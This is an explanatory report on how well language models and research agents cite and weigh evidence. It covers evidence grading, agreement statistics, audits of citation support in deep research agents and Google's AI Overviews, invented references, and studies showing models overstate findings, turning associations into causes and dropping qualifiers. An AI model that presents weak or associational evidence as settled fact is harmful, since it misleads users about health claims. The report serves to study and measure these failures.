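# Can language models reliably grade the quality of the evidence they cite?

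## What does it mean to grade the evidence behind a citation?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often cite articles, web pages or studies when they answer factual questions. Grading the evidence behind a citation means judging how much the source should raise a reader's confidence in the sentence that cites it. People have long done this for published research, especially in medicine, where reviewers and guideline panels use written checklists and rating scales. Researchers now test whether language models can do it too.

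Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps with sleep. It replies that magnesium supplements help people fall asleep faster, and links to a journal article. For that article, researchers followed 48 adults for three months. About half had already decided to take magnesium, and on average those people reported falling asleep twelve minutes sooner than the others.

A careful reader could ask four questions about this answer. The first is whether the article exists. The second is whether it supports the sentence, a property called citation faithfulness. Here it does so only in part, because the researchers observed that people who took magnesium fell asleep sooner, while the chatbot wrote that magnesium was the reason. The third is how good the study is, which takes critical appraisal, a structured judgment of a study's methods, usually with a checklist. The fourth is how strong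 the body of evidence is, meaning all the studies of magnesium and sleep taken together.

A citation can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. A chatbot can cite a real article that has nothing to do with magnesium, report a bad study accurately, or cite an excellent study that is the only positive one out of ten. Search tools mostly help find relevant papers. Vowels and Cummins (2026) point out in *Kurate* that these tools generally do not assess the quality of the evidence in the papers they find.

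Which question matters most depends partly on how the model came to cite the source. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, sorted 134 papers on the subject by method. A model can cite from memory, producing a title and authors from what it learned in training, and the obvious worry then is whether the source exists. More commonly, the system searches first and the model writes from the pages retrieved, as in 58% of the methods that draw on outside sources. Another 18% write the answer first and then look for a source for each claim, which seems likely to favor sources that agree with the claim over those with strong evidence.

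In a further 4%, the model decides while writing when to search again. Deep research agents, which search many sources over many steps and write a report with citations, are closest to this. The survey's literature search dates from February 2025, so the share is probably higher now. An agent that has read forty pages on magnesium has plenty of real sources but still has to judge which ones are reliable.

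### What makes evidence stronger or weaker

The usual ranking of studies starts with how people came to get the treatment. In a randomised trial, chance assigns each participant to the treatment or a comparison group, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. In a cohort study, researchers follow people over time and record who reaches some outcome, without assigning treatments. A case-control study compares people who already have a condition with similar people who do not. A case series describes patients who all received a treatment, with no comparison group. Expert opinion ranks below that because it may rest on long experience but offers no data to inspect.

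The magnesium study is a cohort study, and its weak point is confounding. People who buy supplements may also drink less coffee and go to bed earlier, and either habit could account for the twelve minutes.

The ranking is less reliable than it looks, though. Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance. Its review *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials* pooled 34 earlier comparisons of randomised and observational evidence. The ratio between the two sets of effect estimates was 1.08, where 1 would mean no difference. The reviewers had little confidence in that figure, and an average can hide large differences between individual comparisons.

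Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, compared randomised and non-randomised studies across 346 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies) of drugs. They too found no consistent difference on average. But in 37.6% of the meta-analyses, the two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions about benefit or harm, and in 15.6% they disagreed by more than chance would explain. The non-randomised studies erred in both directions, so a reader who knows only that a study was observational has reason to trust it less but can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

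Sample size also matters. With 48 people, a few unusually good sleepers can shift the average. Statisticians describe this problem in terms of power, the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result given the true size of the effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn's *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) used 23,747 results from Cochrane's database to estimate that the median trial had 13% power. A later analysis of the same database, *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025), put the share of studies that reach 80% between 10.1 and 11.4%.

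Low power also inflates significant results. Suppose the true effect equals one standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate strays by chance. An estimate must be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the conventional 5% level, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.96 times the true effect. Across the database, van Zwet and colleagues expect a just-significant estimate to overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.7. If the magnesium result had come from a randomised trial and only just reached significance, correcting for this would reduce the estimate from twelve minutes to about seven.

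Peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers to criticise a manuscript before publication, catches only some of the worst problems. The *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, once planted nine major errors in each of three trial reports and sent them to its own reviewers. It invited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. The average reviewer spotted about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors, according to figures in *Keep calm and carry on*.

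One paper shows how these signals can fail together. In March 2020 a French team recommended hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, for COVID-19 based on a non-randomised study of 36 patients. According to *COVID-19 Research*, the journal received the manuscript on 16 March and accepted it the next day. That July, Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings* (2020) carried a review by the epidemiologist Frits Rosendaal, who thought the results did not justify any conclusion, but the journal did not retract the paper at the time.

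Greenfield (2024) reported in *RFK Jr. has accused the FDA of suppressing hydroxychloroquine* that the publisher, Elsevier, retracted the paper only in December 2024. By then it was the second-most-cited retracted paper of any kind. One problem was that the researchers had dropped six patients after the study began, and including their results would have changed its positive conclusion. For more than four years before the retraction, a chatbot could have accurately cited this real, peer-reviewed and unretracted paper.

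A bigger study in a more famous journal was no more reliable. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals that linked hydroxychloroquine to reduced survival. Three of the four authors withdrew it two weeks later over doubts about the data, according to *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*. RECOVERY, a large randomised trial, did more to settle the matter. Its investigators announced on the day of the *Lancet* retraction that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospitalised patients, according to the chronology in *COVID-19 therapeutics*.

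Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. It is about the clearest warning a source can carry, but it often comes late, so a paper with no retraction notice may still receive one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years to be retracted. The team also found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from retracted trials. Removing those trials changed the statistical significance of 16% of the affected meta-analyses.

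A more direct test is replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether the result holds. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported attempts to replicate positive findings from 164 papers in 54 journals. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, counting a statistically significant result in the original direction as success. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The replications were large enough that chance explains few of the failures. But the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success, and nobody has tried to replicate most of the individual studies that a chatbot might cite.

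No one of these signals is enough, so graders combine them into a judgment of evidential quality, which is how much a source should raise confidence in a claim, given how researchers designed, ran, checked and repeated the study. The most widely used system for grading a whole body of evidence is GRADE, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines this as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a given range. The group counts more than 120 organisations that endorse or use the system. A panel applying GRADE to magnesium would grade each outcome separately, so the evidence might get moderate certainty for time to fall asleep and very low certainty for side effects.

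### What "reliably" can mean

A model might count as a reliable grader if it agrees with expert graders, gives the same evidence the same grade each time, or changes its conclusions when the evidence gets weaker. Researchers have tested all three, and a model can pass one test while failing another.

Consistency across repeated runs is the easiest kind to check. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a grade of "low" once and "moderate" the next time. Researchers can prevent most of this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, but people using an ordinary chatbot usually can't. Grades should also stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models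 up to sixteen experimental results bearing on one biological hypothesis and asked how probable the hypothesis was. The order of the results affected the answer. Even consistent grades can be wrong, since a model that rated every study excellent would be perfectly consistent.

Letting the quality of evidence affect the conclusion is harder, and it probably matters most to someone reading a chatbot's answer. When asked, a model may say that a magnesium study of 48 self-selected people is weak evidence, then tell the user to take magnesium in its next answer. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them to draw conclusions. All 24 were less sceptical of low-quality findings than the human reviewers.

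Newer models have improved in many ways since then, but Igoe and colleagues still found them better at recognising good evidence than at weighing it. Given one hypothesis that the data supported and one that they didn't, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol rated the supported one higher about three times in four. But overall, their stated probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time.

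The most common test is whether a model agrees with experts, and it needs a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. For example, a human expert and a model might each sort 100 trials by risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth.

| | Model: low risk | Model: high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: low risk | 70 | 10 | 80 |
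| Human: high risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 trials out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them calls 80% of trials low risk, so even if they had sorted at random in those proportions they would both have said "low" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both "high" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone gives 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the two have covered:

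κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give. On a common verbal scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Correcting for chance matters because most trials in the example are low risk. A model that labelled all 100 trials low risk without reading them would also agree with the human 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

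Kappa treats the two raters alike, but researchers testing a model take the human's grades as the standard. Human graders disagree with each other a good deal. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), pairs of experienced reviewers applied GRADE independently, and the kappa for overall quality was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. Agreement was higher in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, where pairs of human reviewers reached between 0.5 and 1.0 on GRADE.

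Training helps raters agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, asked four raters to judge trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis with Cochrane's current checklist for bias. On the first five trials, their agreement was −0.15 on a version of kappa for several raters. The team then wrote instructions specific to the topic. The exercise and the instructions took about 40 hours in total, and agreement on the last eleven trials reached 0.42.

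If two trained reviewers reach 0.44 with each other, a model that reaches 0.44 with one of them is doing about as well as a colleague would, even though the score looks poor. A much higher score against a single reviewer could mean that the model has learned that reviewer's habits as well as their judgment. Using the consensus of two experts as the reference doesn't always solve this problem. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane's ratings of 109 physical therapy trials with the joint ratings of two outside reviewers who had not seen them. On overall risk of bias, under an older version of the checklist, the kappa between the two sets was 0.02, so a model that matched one set perfectly would have scored close to zero against the other.

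## Do the cited sources exist and support what is said?

The simplest part of grading a citation is checking that the source exists and supports the sentence that cites it, because this doesn't require judging the study's quality. Citations from chatbots and research agents still often fail this check. Estimates of the failure rate range from about one claim in nine to well over half, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers count.

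### How researchers measure support

Most audits start by using a program or a language model to split the answer into separate statements. If a chatbot writes that people taking magnesium fell asleep twelve minutes sooner and had no side effects, that makes two statements. The auditors then download the pages that the answer cites, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads each statement alongside the cited page and decides whether the page supports it. A page that reports the twelve minutes but never mentions side effects supports only the first statement.

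Two percentages summarise the results. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. If an answer makes 20 statements that need a citation and its sources fully support 12 of them, its recall is 60%. If 15 of its 24 citations support their statements, its precision is 62.5%. The two percentages can differ widely. An answer that makes 20 such statements but has only one citation, which fully supports its statement, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

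The approach dates from 2021, when Rashkin and colleagues proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* that a response scores 1 in this framework if a human reviewer would agree that it is true given the evidence, and 0 otherwise. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the evidence itself is right. In 2023 Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that uses language models to score each sentence of a response this way and averages the scores.

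Auditors also have to decide whether any source in the answer can support a statement or only the one cited right beside it, and how to count a page that loads for a human reader but blocks automated downloads. A claim that goes somewhat further than its source is hard to classify if the judge can answer only yes or no.

### Deep research agents

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave four deep research agents 100 tasks written by specialists, half in Chinese and half in English. They collected the reports in April and early May 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each citation supported its statement. The share that did, a form of citation precision, was 90% for Perplexity's agent, 84% for Grok's, 81% for Google's and 78% for OpenAI's. Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, compared with 31 for Perplexity's. These figures imply that Google's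 agent also averaged roughly 25 unsupported citations per report. They exclude sentences without citations.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search engines and research agents in August 2025. They used a model to judge every statement against every source the answer listed. Citation accuracy was 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research and 58% for Perplexity's agent. Gemini's agent scored 50% in the results table but 40% in the text.

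Perplexity's agent had scored 90% in the spring. The product may have changed by August, and the judge and the questions were different. More than half of the *DeepTRACE* questions concern contested issues, often with slanted wording, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Scores from different audits therefore don't belong in one ranking.

The team also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. It was 12.5% for GPT-5 deep research, 54% for Gemini and 97.5% for Perplexity. The Perplexity figure is hard to believe. According to the paper, Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four per report supported a statement. But an unsupported rate of 97.5% leaves less than one supported relevant statement per report. These figures conflict unless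 nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. It checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. Pages supported the cited facts much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions were not reliably better. Support fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6. The three open-weight models scored between 24% and 51% on support, and usually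 failed to produce a report with valid citations.

One counting rule probably lowers these scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it. A page that the agent cited for a single number could then count as failing to support several unrelated sentences.

That rule matters less for their other experiment, which varied how much an agent could search. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of two tool calls (each one a search or a similar step), 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Support for Claude Opus 4.6's claims fell less, from 80% to 74% to 58%. At every limit the links worked and the pages were on topic, so a reader who skimmed them would probably notice nothing wrong.

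Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Another possible explanation is that an agent with more material writes more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

In many research systems, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator puts the report together. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where errors enter such systems. They logged what each agent received and compared its output with that input. When a sentence in the final report lacked support, they worked backwards through the logs until they found the agent that had introduced the error.

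One study tested three leading open-source systems on 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, gpt-oss-20b. Agents that condensed one page at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent's page summaries, 0.9% of sampled sentences were wrong. AI-Q's searcher summarises all the pages from a query together, and 62% of its sampled sentences were wrong. This fits the idea that errors arise when a model combines sources, although the agents also ran on different models.

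In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator, but only about 31% of the errors were hallucinations, meaning content that the agent's input didn't support. In the others, the agent had reported its notes correctly but left out a citation, or had relied on notes that had no citation. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit's problem was more serious, since 95% of its errors were hallucinations, and it often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. A reader can't tell from a low recall score alone which of these problems a report has.

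Bookkeeping errors should be easier to fix. Hirsch and colleagues added one instruction to AI-Q's orchestrator, telling it not to use information without citations. Recall on 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. Replacing the researchers' notes with excerpts from the original pages raised recall by about the same amount and precision to 94.1%. The standard errors on recall are three to four percentage points, so part of the gains in recall could be due to chance.

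### Medical answers and Google's AI Overviews

Most people see citations in much shorter answers than these. Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline, to test such answers in medicine. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum for medical advice, and the team put them to five models in January 2024. They counted a statement as supported if any source in the same response supported it, which is a fairly generous rule. Even so, about 30% of statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support. *Nature Communications* published the final version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, in April 2025.

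The most quoted figure from this work is that 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported. A single unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. If each statement in a ten-statement response independently had a 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of responses would pass. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes earlier research in which 50% to 90% of *statements* lacked full support, which appears to be the same range mistakenly applied to statements instead of responses.

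About one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, lacks support, according to a figure widely reported in November 2026. The figure comes from a study that ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an overview. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split these overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages that the overview cited.

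It judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. For 7.0%, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the sources conflicted with each other on 1.4%. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true share of unsupported claims could be lower than 11%, because the researchers couldn't download posts from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. For weather queries, the forecast on a cited page had also often changed by the time the researchers downloaded it.

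The same product looks far worse in *Does the Citation Matter?* by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026). In September 2026 they gave Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. HallOumi, a small open model built to check statements against sources, found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness raised the estimate to 56.7%. Of all the statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

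One study found 11% of claims unsupported and the other about 43%. The subject of the questions doesn't explain the gap, since health was the best category for Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported, although it included only 74 overviews. Difficulty may explain some of it, because half of the trending searches were about sports, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. But even for the simplest health questions, HallOumi found support for only 52% of cited statements.

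The rest probably comes from the judges and the counting rules. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, including pages that made the point in vaguer terms. Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages cited for the particular statement. If this difference matters as much as it seems to, the support for a claim is often somewhere in the list of sources but not on the page linked from the claim.

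### Invented references

Citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is a different failure from citing a source that doesn't exist. Invented references mostly come from models that cite from memory.

In early tests, models often cited sources that did not appear to exist. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests for evidence summaries*, researchers looked up 162 references from a chat tool that ran on GPT-4 and could confirm that 60 (37%) existed. In January 2024, Wu and colleagues tested four models without web access, which gave working links between 40% and 70% of the time. A dead link might once have led to a real page, so the team searched the Internet Archive for a sample of 250. The archive held no more than 6.5% of them for any model, which suggests that the models had invented most of the rest.

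Search removes most of this problem. GPT-4 with web search invented no links in the same study. In the 2026 tests by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks. Weaker models did worse even with search, with 19% of links failing for Llama 4 Maverick and 16% for OSS-120B. Some of those links failed because of paywalls or slow websites, so the share of invented links is lower.

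A reference can also be real but wrong in its details. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 49.34% were correct in every element. A small typing error counted the same as a seriously wrong entry, so the other references were not necessarily invented. A single medical student graded each response.

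*Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* compares the references that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most up-to-date guidelines of the three, but the researchers could not find one of its references anywhere in the scientific literature.

### How well automated judges agree with people

Nearly all the support rates above depend on a model's judgment. *DeepTRACE* alone needed about 80,000 comparisons between a statement and a source, far too many to pay people for. Most teams compared their model's judgments with human judgments on a small sample.

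| Audit | Judge | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 284 pairs of statement and source | 88% with the majority of three doctors |
| Du and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 pairs | 96% where people saw support, 92% where they saw none |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 pairs | correlation of 0.62 |
| Xu and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 100 claims | 98% |
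| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi | 100 statements | 81%, kappa 0.61 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences | 76%, kappa 0.62 |

Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but give no rate of agreement.

The plain percentages overstate agreement because some of it happens by chance. Where researchers report a statistic that corrects for chance, it is close to 0.6. (For yes-or-no labels, a correlation behaves much like Cohen's kappa.) People don't agree perfectly on this task either. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other, though their task was harder because they also had to identify the kind of error. In the SourceCheckup test, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

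A kappa of 0.6 is good enough to detect large differences. Moderate noise in the judge can't explain the fall in GPT-5.4's support rate from 79% to 17%, as long as the judge is about equally noisy at every search depth. A kappa of 0.6 is less adequate for estimating what share of claims lacks support, because judges tend to err in one direction.

HallOumi shows how much this can matter. In the sample of 100 statements, people found 67 supported and HallOumi found 54. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those HallOumi was the stricter one. It therefore recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76%) and wrongly passed 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9%). If the true share of supported statements in the full set is *p*, HallOumi should report

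0.76*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*)

The judge's figure was 47.1%, and solving for *p* gives a corrected figure of 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 statements that people checked, so running the judge on another 12,000 statements would barely narrow the interval.

The judge that Xu and colleagues used made its two errors in the other direction. They sampled 20 claims from each of its five labels to give rare failures as much attention as common successes. All 60 verdicts of "unsupported" held up. One error was among the 20 claims labelled clearly supported, and the other was among the 20 labelled as having vaguer support. Those two labels covered 89% of all claims in the study. If one in twenty of those claims were unsupported, that would add more than four percentage points to the 11% judged unsupported, but two errors are far too few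 to establish that rate.

### A well-supported claim from a weak source

An answer with good recall and precision reports its sources accurately but can still be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against criteria that doctors had written for the question. The correlation between an overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Possible explanations are that Google's model answers largely from memory and adds sources that seem to fit, and that some of the sources are out of date or at odds with medical consensus.

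The support scores also don't measure the quality of the source, such as its study design. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats quality as a separate question. Suppose a chatbot writes that, in a study of 48 adults, those who took magnesium reported falling asleep twelve minutes sooner, and links to the article. Its recall and precision are both 100%, the same as if the source were a randomised trial of 4,800 people.

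## Do models state findings more strongly than the source allows?

Language models often state a finding more strongly than the source they cite, and ordinary support checks often miss this. The chatbot in the magnesium example did this when it presented an association as a cause. Models can also overstate findings in at least four other ways, shown here with invented sources.

| What changes | Source | Answer |
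|---|---|---|
| An association becomes a cause | People who took magnesium fell asleep sooner. | Magnesium helps people fall asleep sooner. |
| A narrow sample becomes everyone | Magnesium improved sleep in women over 70 with insomnia. | Magnesium improves sleep. |
| "May" becomes "does" | Magnesium may reduce night-time waking. | Magnesium reduces night-time waking. |
| A surrogate outcome becomes a health benefit | Magnesium slightly lowered blood pressure. | Magnesium prevents strokes. |
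| The confidence interval disappears | People fell asleep 12 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval: 3 minutes later to 27 minutes sooner). | People fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. |

A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and a treatment can improve one without improving the other. In the last row, the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with magnesium having no effect.

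A literally accurate sentence can still imply too much. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats this as part of the same failure as overstating a finding. If someone asks what to take for insomnia and the chatbot replies that magnesium users fell asleep sooner, most people would understand that as a recommendation.

### Can models tell when a claim goes too far?

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called ForceBench. Each item has a passage and two claims, one that the passage supports and one that goes slightly further. For example, one passage links taking the epilepsy drug sodium valproate during pregnancy to a risk of up to 40% that the child will have a neurodevelopmental disorder. The supported claim is that the drug "is associated with" this risk, and the stronger claim is that the drug "results in" it.

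In other pairs, a trial in children becomes a trial in patients generally, or "as of 2019" becomes "currently". An estimate that each person with Ebola infects around 1.5 to 2.0 others becomes exactly 2.0. The test therefore covers every change in the table except surrogate outcomes, plus one that isn't in the table, old evidence presented as current.

The team drafted 433 candidate items from passages in existing collections of questions with cited answers. Two research assistants independently checked every item, and their agreement on which to accept had a kappa of 0.78. They judged only whether the passage justified the stronger claim, not whether the claim was true. The final test has 198 pairs.

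In May 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash judged the claims in each pair separately. When asked only whether the passage supported the claim, the models failed to rate the weaker claim higher on 47.2% of pairs. When asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage justified, they failed on 24.5%. Listing the five kinds of overstatement in the prompt did not change that rate. When the prompt listed irrelevant criteria, such as clarity of writing, they failed on 50.9%, so the improvement came from asking about strength.

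A tie counted as a failure, and ties are easy to produce when the main options are "fully supported", "partially supported" and "unsupported". This may partly explain why a program that only counted shared words failed less often (32.8%) than the models did with the ordinary prompt. A program that also looked for lost qualifiers such as "may" failed on 23.2% of pairs, about the same as the models with the better prompt, although its designers had these overstatements in mind.

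These results help explain why ordinary support checks miss overstatement. The cited page is about the right subject and usually contains the right numbers, so a judge has to notice a missing qualification rather than a wrong fact.

More careful checks test for overstatement directly. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a citation-checking prompt that instructs the judge to preserve conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a checklist to test whether a summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests", or turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. Audits that check only whether a source supports a claim probably count some overstated claims as supported, so their scores for citation recall and precision may be too high.

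ForceBench can't show how much models overstate findings, because Wang and colleagues chose passages where overstatement was easy to construct and tested models on checking claims rather than writing them.

### How often models overstate what they summarise

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) reported the largest early test of models as writers. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, some in early 2024 and the rest in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantifier, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

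One original abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, improved blood sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week limit.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The share was higher in the summaries by newer models, and for most of them it rose further when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

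| Model (March 2025) | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make inaccuracies more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation.

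They also report that Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised. This is only mildly reassuring, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 of the 100 medical summaries, twice as often as the originals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The study compared models with people using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries generalised about as often as the articles themselves. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times more likely" to generalise than the human ones. This figure is a ratio of odds, so the difference in percentages is smaller than it sounds. If 30% of human summaries generalised, nearly five times the odds would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as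 many. The human writers were experts writing for other experts, so summaries from a university press office might compare less well with the models'.

The measure also counts small changes in wording, which is another reason for caution. For example, it counts changing "bariatric surgery was associated with" a lower incidence of cancer to "is associated with". But readers seem to notice such changes. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two models research conclusions in different wordings. Respondents judged past-tense conclusions to apply less broadly than unqualified present-tense ones, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

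The same study may help explain why models write this way. When asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect, 64% of people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually chose "This study suggests", as people did.

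### Newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it. The models rewrote 397 scientific findings as news and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with the original without being told which was which.

The headline result is that up to 75% of rewrites changed the certainty, and that most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Those figures come mainly from small models. The results for larger ones are more mixed:

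| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |

Whether a model overstates or understates findings may depend on the setting. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific findings twice as often as it raised it, but did the opposite with radiology reports.

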